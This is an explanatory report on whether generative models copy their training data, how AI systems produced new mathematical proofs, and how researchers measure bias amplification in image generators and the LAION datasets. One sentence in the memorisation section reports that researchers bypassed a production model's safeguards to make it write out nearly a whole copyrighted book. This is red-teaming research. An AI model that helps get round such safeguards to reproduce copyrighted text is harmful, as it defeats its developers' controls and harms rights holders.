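At 300 steps per picture, a network trained on LAION-5B would start copying after nearly 2 trillion steps, far more than anyone could run. But the figure of 300 comes from one small network. Doubling the network's width halved both the time to good quality and the time to copying. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, reached both points in far fewer steps.

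In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) think this work has largely settled why large models do not copy. Their own experiments used 2,048 to 16,384 small colour pictures and networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. Larger datasets delayed copying and improved the best picture quality reached before it began. Larger networks also gave better pictures but started copying sooner. Using extra GPUs to train a bigger network for longer on the same pictures therefore raises the risk of copying, while adding pictures lowers it.

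Marion and Wu note that a model can be good at making new pictures (novelty) but bad at matching the distribution of the data (fidelity). Standard quality scores such as FID did not separate the two. The scores were almost the same whether Marion and Wu compared the generated pictures with the training set or with unseen pictures, even while the model was shifting from new pictures to copies. In some runs, fidelity also got worse for a while and then recovered, although the training error was low throughout, and they could not explain why. They consider the main open question to be what a network learns before it starts copying. This is also the key question for a skew such as the lawyers' 70%, because developers stop training during that period.

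### Measured cases of copying

Large image generators copy some of their training pictures. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, using Stable Diffusion, an early open generator trained on part of LAION. They selected the 350,000 training pictures with the most duplicates and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each. If many of the 500 were almost identical, the model had probably memorised a training picture. They found 109 near-exact copies of training pictures among the 175 million generated. Most of the copied pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training data, but the team had tested only heavily duplicated pictures.

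Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) used a looser test in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* and found more copying. They counted a generated picture as a match if it reproduced a recognisable part of a training picture, such as an object or a background. About 1.9% of Stable Diffusion's pictures matched one of the 12 million training pictures checked. The model had trained on many more, so the true share was probably higher.

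The exact denoiser gives a duplicated picture more weight, and the network also trains on it more often. The theories above assume that the pictures are all different, so the size of a web-scale dataset does little to stop a model from copying a film poster that appears in it thousands of times. Duplication explains only part of the copying, though. Carlini and colleagues also extracted 1,280 pictures from models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. After removing the duplicates and retraining, they could still extract 986.

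Later work has found longer copies in language models. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested open models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. It had memorised little of most other books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to write out nearly all of the same book. Quotations and whole copies of a book this popular are common on the web.

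### Recombination in text

A text model with the lowest possible log loss on its training data would recite that data, just as the exact denoiser reproduces its training pictures. A passage of 50 words usually occurs only once in the training data, or several times with the same continuation, so minimizing the loss requires giving the word that came next a probability of 1.

A language model cannot easily store copies of trillions of training tokens, because it has far fewer parameters than tokens. It uses the same parameters for all passages and gives similar vectors to words and phrases that occur in similar contexts, so what it learns from sentences about solicitors and barristers also changes its predictions for lawyers. It can learn the form of a sonnet from poems and the parts of a boiler from repair manuals, and combine the two if a user asks for a sonnet about a boiler.

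Choosing each word at random from the plausible options makes exact repetition unlikely. If ten words are plausible at each position, there are 10²⁰ possible passages of 20 words, several million times the number of tokens in the largest published training sets, so most of those passages cannot have occurred in the data. A passage with new wording can still have entirely conventional content.

In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), Merrill, Smith and Elazar measured how much of the wording generated by a family of open models was new. They searched the models' whole training set for the word sequences that the models generated. Sequences of more than four tokens were new less often than in human writing, and shorter ones were new more often. Among these early models, the larger ones copied more, even though their predictions were better.

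### Language models against people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) measured creativity more directly by giving people and models the same short word test. Each participant names ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible, and a program measures how far apart they are. GPT-4 scored higher than the average of 100,000 people, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any of the models. The models are now several generations old, and naming unrelated nouns is only a small part of creative work.

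Research ideas are a harder test of originality. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in language technology to write project proposals and had a model write proposals on the same topics. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, rated the model's proposals 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' 4.84. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team recruited 43 researchers to carry out proposals from both groups, each spending more than 100 hours. When reviewers judged the finished projects, the scores for the model's ideas fell much further than those for the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared. Some of the ideas that had seemed original did not work well in practice.

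In fiction, the outcome depended on training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages that models and trained writers wrote in the style of well-known authors. Expert readers clearly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples, but they preferred the model's passages after the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works. Further training on a few books by the right author achieved what training on a web-scale dataset had not. None of the three comparisons measures variety across many answers, where different models can produce similar work.

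### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

Mathematics offers a stricter test of originality, because experts know which methods already exist and a computer can check proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture dates from 2002 and is about puzzles with many unknowns, where each constraint links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that no fast method can distinguish puzzles in which almost all constraints can be satisfied together from those in which almost none can, unless a very large class of other hard problems also has fast methods. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it as one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science.

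Proofs in this area often rely on a code, which rewrites a short answer as a long string so that a checker can detect errors by reading a few positions. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the paper the night it was released. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her messages about it in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". This code differs from the two best-known constructions, the long code and the short code. She had expected a proof to use the half-space code, and still thought that might work.

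Moshkovitz was much less impressed by the writing. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and found that it cited irrelevant work and referred to earlier results without explaining why they applied. The proof checker Lean accepts a version of the proof, which establishes that the conjecture is true. Lean cannot be used to check whether an idea is new, so the claim of novelty rests on Moshkovitz's judgement. She reached it within hours, and Aaronson noted the next day that hardly anyone had understood any of the released proofs. Still, few people are better placed to recognise a known code, and she probably had little reason to be generous to a program that had solved her own problem.

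Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" since 2021, meaning that they string together pieces of their training text. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) uses the phrase ironically. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The models drew on existing mathematics, as human mathematicians do, but nobody had written these proofs before, so the models cannot have copied them whole.

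It is harder to establish whether a model copied part of an argument when its training data are secret. OpenAI's model had already solved a problem about the equations of fluid flow in September, when the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was working with Alpöge on related questions. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account that the two had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the drafts or had access to them, and OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, by his account, received no answer. Outsiders cannot rule out that the model used the drafts, though this account does not show that it did.

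### What reinforcement learning adds

More training text alone cannot explain such proofs. Developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it can improve without new human text.

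In January 2025, DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of V3 without first showing it worked solutions. The model's first-attempt success rate on problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The pretraining data did not change, so data scale cannot account for the improvement.

Some of that gain may have already been present in a weaker form. Suppose a pretrained model finds the right solution once in 1,000 attempts. Given 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to one in two, the model has only become much better at producing something it could already produce, even though it seems to have acquired a new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity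 in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* With enough attempts, pretrained models caught up with their reinforcement-trained versions and sometimes overtook them. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained for longer in *ProRL*, and their trained model solved some tasks that the pretrained model never solved, however many attempts it had.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both results can be right because the effect depends on what the pretrained model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning makes that solution more frequent. If it can carry out each step but never puts them together, the difficulty is combining them. If it lacks some of the steps, it has to acquire them first. Qu studied this with artificial tasks and three small language models, so it is still a conjecture that the explanation applies to frontier models.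 The findings do suggest that pretraining data supply most of the steps and reinforcement learning helps to assemble them.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how far this applies to the Unique Games proof, because the company did not describe the model's training when it released the results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most thorough public service. This computing took place after all training had finished, and it gave the model time to try approaches and discard those that failed.

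## How amplification is measured, and why the baseline decides the answer

A model can generate entirely new pictures of lawyers and still show men in 60%, 70% or 85% of them. To find the share, researchers generate many pictures from the same prompt and label the apparent gender of the person in each. They then compare the result with a baseline:

amplification = share of outputs that fit the stereotype − share in the baseline

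The answer is in percentage points, and a negative number means that the model reduced the skew.

### One set of pictures, three baselines

Suppose a researcher generates 500 pictures of lawyers and finds 310 men, or 62%. Another 500 pictures would give a slightly different share. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) = 0.043

so the model's long-run share of men is probably between 58% and 66%. Larger samples narrow this range slowly. For a share of 70%, the margin is 9 points with 100 pictures, 4 points with 500 and 0.9 points with 10,000.

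If 70% of the lawyers in the training data are men, the model has reduced the skew by 8 points, to 62%. If the 70% is itself an estimate from a sample of 500 training pictures, the margin of error on the difference is 5.9 points, so there is still a reduction. If 60% of practising lawyers are men, the generated pictures are consistent with the profession, because 60% is within the margin of error around 62%. Compared with an equal split, men are over-represented by 12 points, and the formula counts this as amplification even though an equal split has no skew to amplify.

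The same 500 pictures are therefore less biased than the training data, faithful to the profession, and biased when measured against an equal split. Labour statistics show whether the pictures depict a profession accurately, while an equal split is an ideal that someone has to argue for. Smith and colleagues found that many audits report the distance from an ideal without specifying how large a gap would be acceptable. One audit they cite set a limit of five points either side of US workforce statistics, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell within it.

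### The cooking pictures

Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced the measure in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) for programs that label pictures instead of generating them. They trained one on photographs of 212 activities, labelled with the activity and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training pictures of cooking. The program identified the cook as a woman in 84% of the cooking pictures it labelled from a new set in the same collection, an amplification of 17 percentage points.

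Amplification averaged 5.0 points over all activities, although fewer than half showed any. Activities that were already very skewed tended to become more so, with an average of 7.2 points where one gender made up at least 70% of the people in the training pictures.

A labelling program can amplify bias by always choosing the most likely label, whereas an image generator samples at random. Suppose the person at a stove is blurred, and the program estimates a 67% chance that the person is a woman. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will label every such figure a woman. With the same estimate, a generator would produce about 67 women in 100 pictures. Zhao and colleagues adjusted a labelling program's answers to keep the overall shares of women and men closer to those in the training data, which reduced the amplification by 40.5% with little loss of accuracy.

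### Comparisons with the real world

Early studies of image generators used a different baseline. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri et al., 2022) compared Stable Diffusion's output with US labour statistics, using 100 generated faces for each of ten occupations. By its measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% in the US workforce. All the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were women.

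A sample of 100 is large enough to establish gaps of this size, but it cannot show where they came from, because photographs on the web are not a random sample of the workforce. If 99% of the software developers in the training pictures were white, the model did not amplify the bias. One of the team's results suggests that labour statistics are a poor guide to what the model learned. In the US, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. Exaggerating the real figures would not reverse their order, so the model probably picked up how pictures and captions on the web portray the two jobs.

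Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) brought the issue to a wider public. Its reporters analysed more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images, including 300 for each of 14 jobs, and used US labour statistics for comparison. About 70% of the generated fast-food workers had darker skin, although 70% of US fast-food workers are white. The match was much closer for lawyers, as more than 80% of the generated lawyers had lighter skin and more than 80% of US lawyers are white.

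Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023) introduced an interview with the Bloomberg reporters by saying that AI was amplifying bias, not just replicating it. That is correct if the baseline is the US workforce. *Stable Biases*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model may amplify biases "in its training data", but Bloomberg had not measured the training data.

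### Stable Diffusion against its own training data

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) made that comparison in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They could do so because Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, which was public. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training pictures with the occupation in the caption and generated 500 pictures from each of four short prompts. They kept pictures with a single face and used CLIP to label its gender, discarding faces where CLIP's probability was below 90%.

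Some occupations skew towards women and others towards men, so the team measured the distance from an equal split:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Here *G* and *T* are the percentages of women in the generated and the training pictures. The formula misleads when a model reverses a skew. Women were 30% of the surgeons in the training pictures but 82% of those generated from one prompt, which the formula would score as 12 points of amplification. The team left such reversals out of its averages.

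In the remaining cases, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the skew by 12.57 points on average. The 25% and 10% that Smith and colleagues cite for women engineers come from the paper's opening illustration. In the detailed results, women were 20.6% of the engineers in the training pictures and between 0% and 10.6% of those in the generated pictures, depending on the prompt and model version.

The results for lawyers are close to the running example, since 72.4% of the lawyers in the LAION sample were men. The table gives the figures for version 1.4.

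| Prompt | Men among generated lawyers | Difference from training data |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of the face of a lawyer | 73.5% | +1.1 points |
| A portrait photo of a lawyer | 92.0% | +19.6 points |
| A photo of a lawyer smiling | 61.0% | −11.4 points |
| A photo of a lawyer at work | 52.3% | −20.1 points |

An audit based on a single prompt is weak evidence about a model. A researcher who used only the first prompt would conclude that the model copies its data, while one who used only "portrait photo" would report severe amplification. Results from the other two prompts would suggest that the model corrects the skew.

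### Captions that mention gender and prompts that do not

Seshadri and colleagues suspected that their prompts and the training captions were not comparable. None of the prompts indicated gender, but 59.5% of the captions did, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. It appeared in the captions for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones.

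Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of lawyers, 70 of men and 30 of women, and the captions mention gender at roughly the rates found for mechanics, in 21 of the pictures of men and 20 of those of women. That leaves 59 captions that don't mention gender, and 49 of them, or 83%, belong to pictures of men. The prompt "a photo of a lawyer" resembles these captions, so a model that had learned them perfectly would show men in 83% of its pictures. Compared with the 70% of men among all the lawyers in the training data, this looks like 13 percentage points of amplification, although the model has only reproduced the proportion of men in the pictures whose captions don't mention gender.

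The team tested the idea by changing which training pictures it compared with the generated ones. It excluded pictures whose captions mention gender, used a separate language model to find the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt, or did both. Choosing similar captions also removed some differences in subject. For example, the captions containing "president" included heads of companies and a basketball official, while the generated presidents were mostly national leaders.

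| Training pictures in the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions that do not mention gender | 4.35 points |

The generated pictures are the same in every row. About two thirds of the amplification disappeared because the baseline changed.

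In a final experiment, the team used the training captions as prompts, which reduced amplification to 0.68 points. This figure slightly understates the amplification because more than half of those captions specify a gender, and the generated images matched it 98% of the time. For captions that do not mention gender, the amplification was 2.05 points. Rewording the captions made little difference, so the model was not simply reproducing memorised pictures.

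### Whether this clears the model

The matched comparison suggests that the training process causes little of the amplification. When prompts resembled the text in its training data, Stable Diffusion stayed close to the proportions in that data. The remaining amplification is unexplained and ranges from 1.1 points for "a photo of the face of" to 8.7 points for "a portrait photo of". The text encoder and the default sampling settings may contribute, but the experiment could not separate their effects from those of the rest of the model.

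The matched comparison does not show that the finished product is free of amplification, because users write short prompts. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training pictures, but only 1.6% of those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for "a photo of the face of a mechanic". The unmatched comparison is the relevant one for a user who wants a typical mechanic, while the matched comparison helps the developer find the cause. If the captions are responsible, retraining on the same captions will not help. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting them to resemble what users type.

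Researchers who agree to use the training data as the baseline can still disagree about which pictures to count. A caption search for "lawyer" misses a photograph of a lawyer in court captioned "closing arguments". In an earlier study, Friedrich and colleagues selected LAION pictures by how well they matched the prompt, whatever their captions, and found amplification.

### Image models without prompts

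Training without text avoids mismatches between captions and prompts. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on pictures alone. They also left out guidance, the setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely. One training set was CelebA, about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes such as "male", "young" and "smiling". The team generated 10,000 faces at each stage of training. One classifier labelled both these faces and a set of real photographs the generator had not seen.

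The proportions changed very little. The average shift fell to 0.71 points for clear-cut attributes such as "male", but was 3.25 points or more for attributes that are a matter of degree, such as "young" or "big nose". On fashion photographs, the corresponding figures were 0.98 and 4.73 points. These figures ignore direction, so a change from 70% to 73% counts the same as a change from 70% to 67%. They limit how large the average amplification could be, but do not show that any occurred.

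Zhang and colleagues trace the difference between the two groups of attributes to the classifier. It gives each face a score and applies the label if the score is above a cut-off. If all the scores rise by a small amount *d*, the measured share rises by

shift = the share of faces that scored within *d* below the cut-off

Suppose the generated faces look slightly younger than the real ones. If this moves 3% of faces across the cut-off for "young", the measured share of young people rises by 3 percentage points. An equally small change in how masculine the faces look changes the measured share of men much less, because few faces lie near the line between "male" and "female". People also disagree more about attributes with many borderline cases. In an earlier study of CelebA that Zhang and colleagues cite, two annotators usually agreed on the clear-cut attributes but agreed much less often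 on the others.

A diffusion model trained only to fit a collection of faces can keep the gender ratio to within about one percentage point. This agrees with the theory that training should reproduce a skew in the data, and it makes the denoising network a less likely source of large amplification. But the test used small pictures of celebrities. A generator trained on billions of captioned pictures has to learn a separate proportion for every subject, often from few examples.

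### Everyday situations

Most audits cover occupations, partly because governments publish statistics on them. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) also covers activities, places and objects. The researchers wrote 3,217 prompts with no intended reference to gender, such as "a person is brushing their teeth", and generated 200 pictures per prompt from each of five open models in the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families. After they removed pictures with no recognisable person or with both men and women, 2.29 million remained.

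Women made up 88% of the people in pictures of baby care and 83% in pictures of shopping, but only 8% for car maintenance and 2% for football. They were 34% of the people doing regular work and 24% of those in activities involving money. Pictures of a person with an object were more balanced, with women at around 40% for a typical object. Occupations were the most skewed, and many produced almost only men. Studies limited to occupations have therefore measured the skew where it is greatest.

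These figures show a strong and consistent skew, but most of them cannot show amplification because there is no baseline to compare them with. Workforce statistics don't cover associations such as people standing next to a guitar, and the developers have not published the training sets. Girrbach and colleagues could make a numerical comparison only for the 365 occupations with US data. They hypothesize that the models exaggerate the other associations too.

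The occupation results also suggest that some models exaggerate male majorities more than female ones. In occupations where most US workers are men, all five models enlarged the majority in 79% to 88% of cases. Where most workers are women, Flux enlarged the majority in 61% of cases and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in 41%. If a model amplified every skew, it would add women to nursing as readily as it adds men to construction. A general tendency to draw men would enlarge male majorities and shrink female ones, which is closer to the pattern for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. An average over all occupations can hide which of these faults a model has.

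### Errors in the labels

All these studies use software to label the people in the pictures, and its mistakes can create or hide amplification. If the software mislabels 5% of men and 5% of women, the measured share of men will be 68% in training images where the true share is 70%, and 81.5% in generated images where the true share is 85%. A true amplification of 15 points then shrinks to 13.5. Errors that affect both sets equally tend to make the measured change too small.

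The greater danger is a labeller that handles real and generated pictures differently. If it labels the training photographs perfectly but mistakes 10% of the generated women for men, a model that produces 70% men, the same share as in its training data, will appear to produce 73%. Those 3 points of false amplification are nearly as much as Seshadri and colleagues still found after matching the captions. They reduced this risk by asking seven people to label 200 pictures, some from the training data and some generated. CLIP agreed with the majority on 98% of them. Girrbach and colleagues' labeller was right on 228 of 229 pictures in a standard test, but that test did not include pictures from the five generators.

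A gender labeller that is accurate on clear faces can still skew the measurement, because researchers discard the unclear ones. Girrbach and colleagues removed 302,829 pictures in which no person had a recognisable gender, often because the figures were small, blurred or partly hidden. This is harmless only if men and women are equally easy to recognise. If the labeller is more often unsure about women in helmets and overalls than about men in them, removing the unclear pictures will make the model's building sites look more male than they are.

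Surroundings can mislead a labeller too, since a model that associates kitchens with women may label a person as a woman because the picture shows a kitchen. Girrbach and colleagues cut each person out of the picture before labelling. Clothes and hair remain, and software may interpret these using the same stereotypes that the study is meant to measure. In the work on Stable Diffusion, CLIP's text encoder processed the prompts and CLIP then labelled the results, so the generator and the labeller shared a component.

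These labels describe only how a person looks. A generated figure has no gender identity that a label could misstate, but the categories still limit what a study can find. When Girrbach and colleagues added "nonbinary" to the options, their labeller assigned it to 332 of about 5.7 million figures. The low count may reflect the pictures, the labeller's tendency to avoid the word, or the fact that being nonbinary has no particular appearance.

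Race is harder to label than gender. Bianchi and colleagues averaged CLIP's vectors for photographs of people who had identified themselves as White, Black or Asian, and assigned each generated face to the nearest average. Faces that looked Latino or Middle Eastern had to go into one of these three groups. The team compared the assignments with labour statistics, which record how people describe themselves. Bloomberg classified skin tone instead and acknowledged that it is not the same as race, but the available employment figures were by race. These methods can detect a gap as large as the one for software developers, whose generated faces were almost all visibly pale, but a racial difference of a few points could come entirely from how the faces were labelled.

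## What web-scale datasets contain and what changes as they grow

Web-scale datasets do not come with counts of the men and women in them, so Seshadri and colleagues estimated the shares from samples. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled every person their software could find in LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B with about 400 million image-text pairs.

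### Who is in LAION-400M

Some links were dead by the time the team downloaded the pictures in September 2022, but 376 million pairs remained. An object detector drew a box around each person. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software and human judges did not reliably agree about gender below that size. That left 200 million people in 108 million pictures.

To train a gender classifier, the team had three models that accept both images and text label 3 million of the boxes as "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". It kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had received the same label from all three models, and trained the classifier on most of them. The classifier then labelled all 200 million people. Its labels matched human labels in 95% of cases on one independent collection of photographs and 90% on another. The team built a race classifier with seven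 categories in a similar way. Its labels matched those of human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other, but the judges disagreed fairly often.

About 42% of the people are men and 35% are women, while the rest have no clear gender label. Men therefore make up about 55% of those with a clear label, a much weaker skew than the 72.4% that Seshadri and colleagues found for lawyers in their LAION sample. A dataset can be nearly balanced overall and still be heavily skewed for a particular word. More than half of the people have no clear race label. White people make up 28% of the total, about four times the share of Black people, the next largest group.

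Such counts depend on the labelling software. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled a million links from the larger dataset. They used the version that LAION released in 2024 after withdrawing the original over harmful content. Fewer than half of the links still worked, and the pictures contained about 80,000 usable faces. One widely used classifier labelled 57% to 61% of the faces as male, depending on the part of the dataset, while another labelled more than 70% as male. The sampling error is about half a percentage point, so nearly all of the difference comes from the software. Both classifiers labelled more faces as male than female, most faces as White, and the women as younger on average than the men. Men were also over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones.

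### Crime words in the captions

Girrbach and colleagues also looked at which groups appear with which words. They collected all pictures whose captions contained at least one of 63 crime-related words, left out those with unclear or mixed labels, and compared each group's share with its usual share in the dataset:

change = share among pictures with crime words ÷ usual share − 1

A group that usually makes up 10% of the people but 15% of those in pictures with crime words would score +50%.

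| Group | Change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The share of people labelled Middle Eastern roughly triples, but from a low base, since they are a small group in the dataset. The figures do not show what the people were doing. A caption about a crime can accompany a picture of a victim, a police officer or an actor. A model trained on these image-caption pairs can still learn to associate the people pictured with crime, because the caption does not indicate each person's role.

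The tone of the captions also differs between groups. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The share was highest for people labelled Middle Eastern, at 40%.

### What a good fit between data and model shows

With these labels, the team could test whether a model's skews follow those in the data. It used a long list of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that appear in at least 100 captions. Among the pictures captioned with each word that showed only women or only men, it calculated the share that showed women. It then generated pictures of the same categories with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, aiming for 100 with a single person of recognisable gender, and calculated the same share.

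The two shares rose and fell together. A straight line predicting the model's share from the dataset's share accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation between categories (R²). CLIP doesn't generate pictures to count, so the team measured how much closer each word's vector was to pictures of women than to pictures of men. For this measure, a straight line accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in one model, depending on which photographs the team used.

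A good fit of this kind shows that the model got its skews from the data, but not whether the model amplified them. The table gives the share of men that three imaginary models would generate for each of four occupations.

| Men in the training pictures | Exact copy | Every skew enlarged by half | Ten points more men throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
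| 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 95% | 90% |

Each model's points lie on a straight line, so R² is 100% for all three. Only the slope and height of the lines show that the second model amplifies every skew and that the third adds men everywhere.

Part of the remaining 30% to 40% of the variation probably comes from labelling errors and indirect associations, so it does not measure amplification either. A word that rarely appears with people can pick up a gender association from words that often appear beside it. Girrbach and colleagues also tried fitting curves instead of straight lines, but this raised R² by only one to three points. They used LAION-400M as a stand-in for the true training data, since both versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, and their short prompts differ from the captions. They treat amplification by the models as one of several possible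 explanations.

The team tried the same analysis for race, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not White. The fit of 60% to 70% therefore applies only to gender.

### From 400 million to 2 billion pairs

Enlarging a dataset may or may not change its proportions. Suppose 70% of the lawyers pictured in a dataset are men. If the developer collects ten times as many pictures from the same kinds of website, the number of male lawyers grows tenfold but their share stays at 70%. The share can rise or fall if the extra pictures come from different kinds of website, or if the developer has to relax the filters to find enough of them.

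Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the 2.32 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. They randomly sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. They used a language program to score each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and flagged any caption with at least one score above 0.5.

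The share of captions flagged rose from 0.298% in the smaller dataset to 0.344% in the larger one, an increase of 15%. The published figure of about 12% is more cautious because it compares the bottom of the margin of error for the larger dataset with the top of the margin for the smaller one. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The total number of flagged captions grew much faster than their share, from roughly 1.2 million to 8 million, mainly because the larger dataset was almost six times the size of the smaller one.

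The rates are so low that the program's mistakes matter. One caption that crossed the threshold, with an aggression score of 0.517, was a joke asking readers to tell a man to burn his trousers. If such errors are equally common in both datasets, the increase is still real, but the true rates are lower than the measured ones.

The datasets also differed in how they were filtered. The LAION builders required a CLIP score of at least 0.3 for LAION-400M, but lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for the English pairs in LAION-5B. Birhane and colleagues name the looser cut-off as a possible cause of the increase, and say the larger crawl may also have reached worse parts of the web. The comparison shows that this expansion made the captions slightly worse, but not that growth generally does.

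### The face-labelling test

The same team tested models with an identical design, each trained on one of the two datasets. The models came from OpenCLIP, an open project that builds its own versions of CLIP. The test pictures were 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt against a plain white background. For each portrait, the model chose the best match from eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

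| Result for the largest design tested | Trained on 400 million pairs | Trained on 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All faces labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |

In the same comparison, the model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer who looked only at that standard benchmark would have seen a modest improvement.

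The model had to give each face one of the eight labels, seven of which are insulting, so the percentages do not estimate how often it would call someone a criminal in ordinary use. OpenAI's own CLIP gave an insulting label to 87% of the faces. Birhane and colleagues warn that a synonym for "human being", a different sentence around the label or a smaller model could reverse such results.

Their next paper confirmed part of this warning. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, repeated the test with 14 models. In the larger design, the move to 2 billion pairs raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller designs, the same move lowered it by 20% and 47%. Labels comparing people to apes became less common with more data. (The 65% may mean percentage points, because the rise from 14.0% to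 77.4% in the earlier paper is 63 points.)

The 14 models allow few comparisons between the two datasets. Only three designs had versions trained on both, and some of the 14 models were copies saved at neighbouring stages of the same training run. Only one of the three designs was large, so the evidence that more data has a bad effect on larger models comes from a single design.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tested OpenCLIP models with two other collections of pictures: FairFace, which contains cropped faces, and PATA, which shows people in everyday scenes. They measured the relative gap between groups:

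gap = higher rate ÷ lower rate − 1

If a model gives a crime label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the gap is 0.5, because the first rate is 50% higher than the second. For race, the researchers averaged the gaps over all pairs of groups. They conclude that bias increased when the dataset grew from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs, but their detailed results are less consistent. The table shows the gaps for crime labels.

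| Model and pictures | Gender gap, 400 million → 2 billion | Race gap, 400 million → 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, FairFace | 0.45 → 1.07 | 1.64 → 1.30 |
| Larger model, FairFace | 2.18 → 2.65 | 2.76 → 4.02 |
| Smaller model, PATA | 1.86 → 1.98 | 0.69 → 1.34 |
| Larger model, PATA | 3.10 → 1.24 | 2.18 → 4.64 |

The gaps for gender and race each rose in three of the four cases. Al Sahili and colleagues also measured gaps for words about warmth and competence. With those included, 14 of the 24 gaps rose and 10 fell, so the number of rises was not much more than the 12 expected by chance. Relative gaps are also unstable when the labels are rare. These models gave crime labels to only 3% to 8% of the pictures, and a difference between 1% and 2% produces the same relative gap as one between 20% and 40%.

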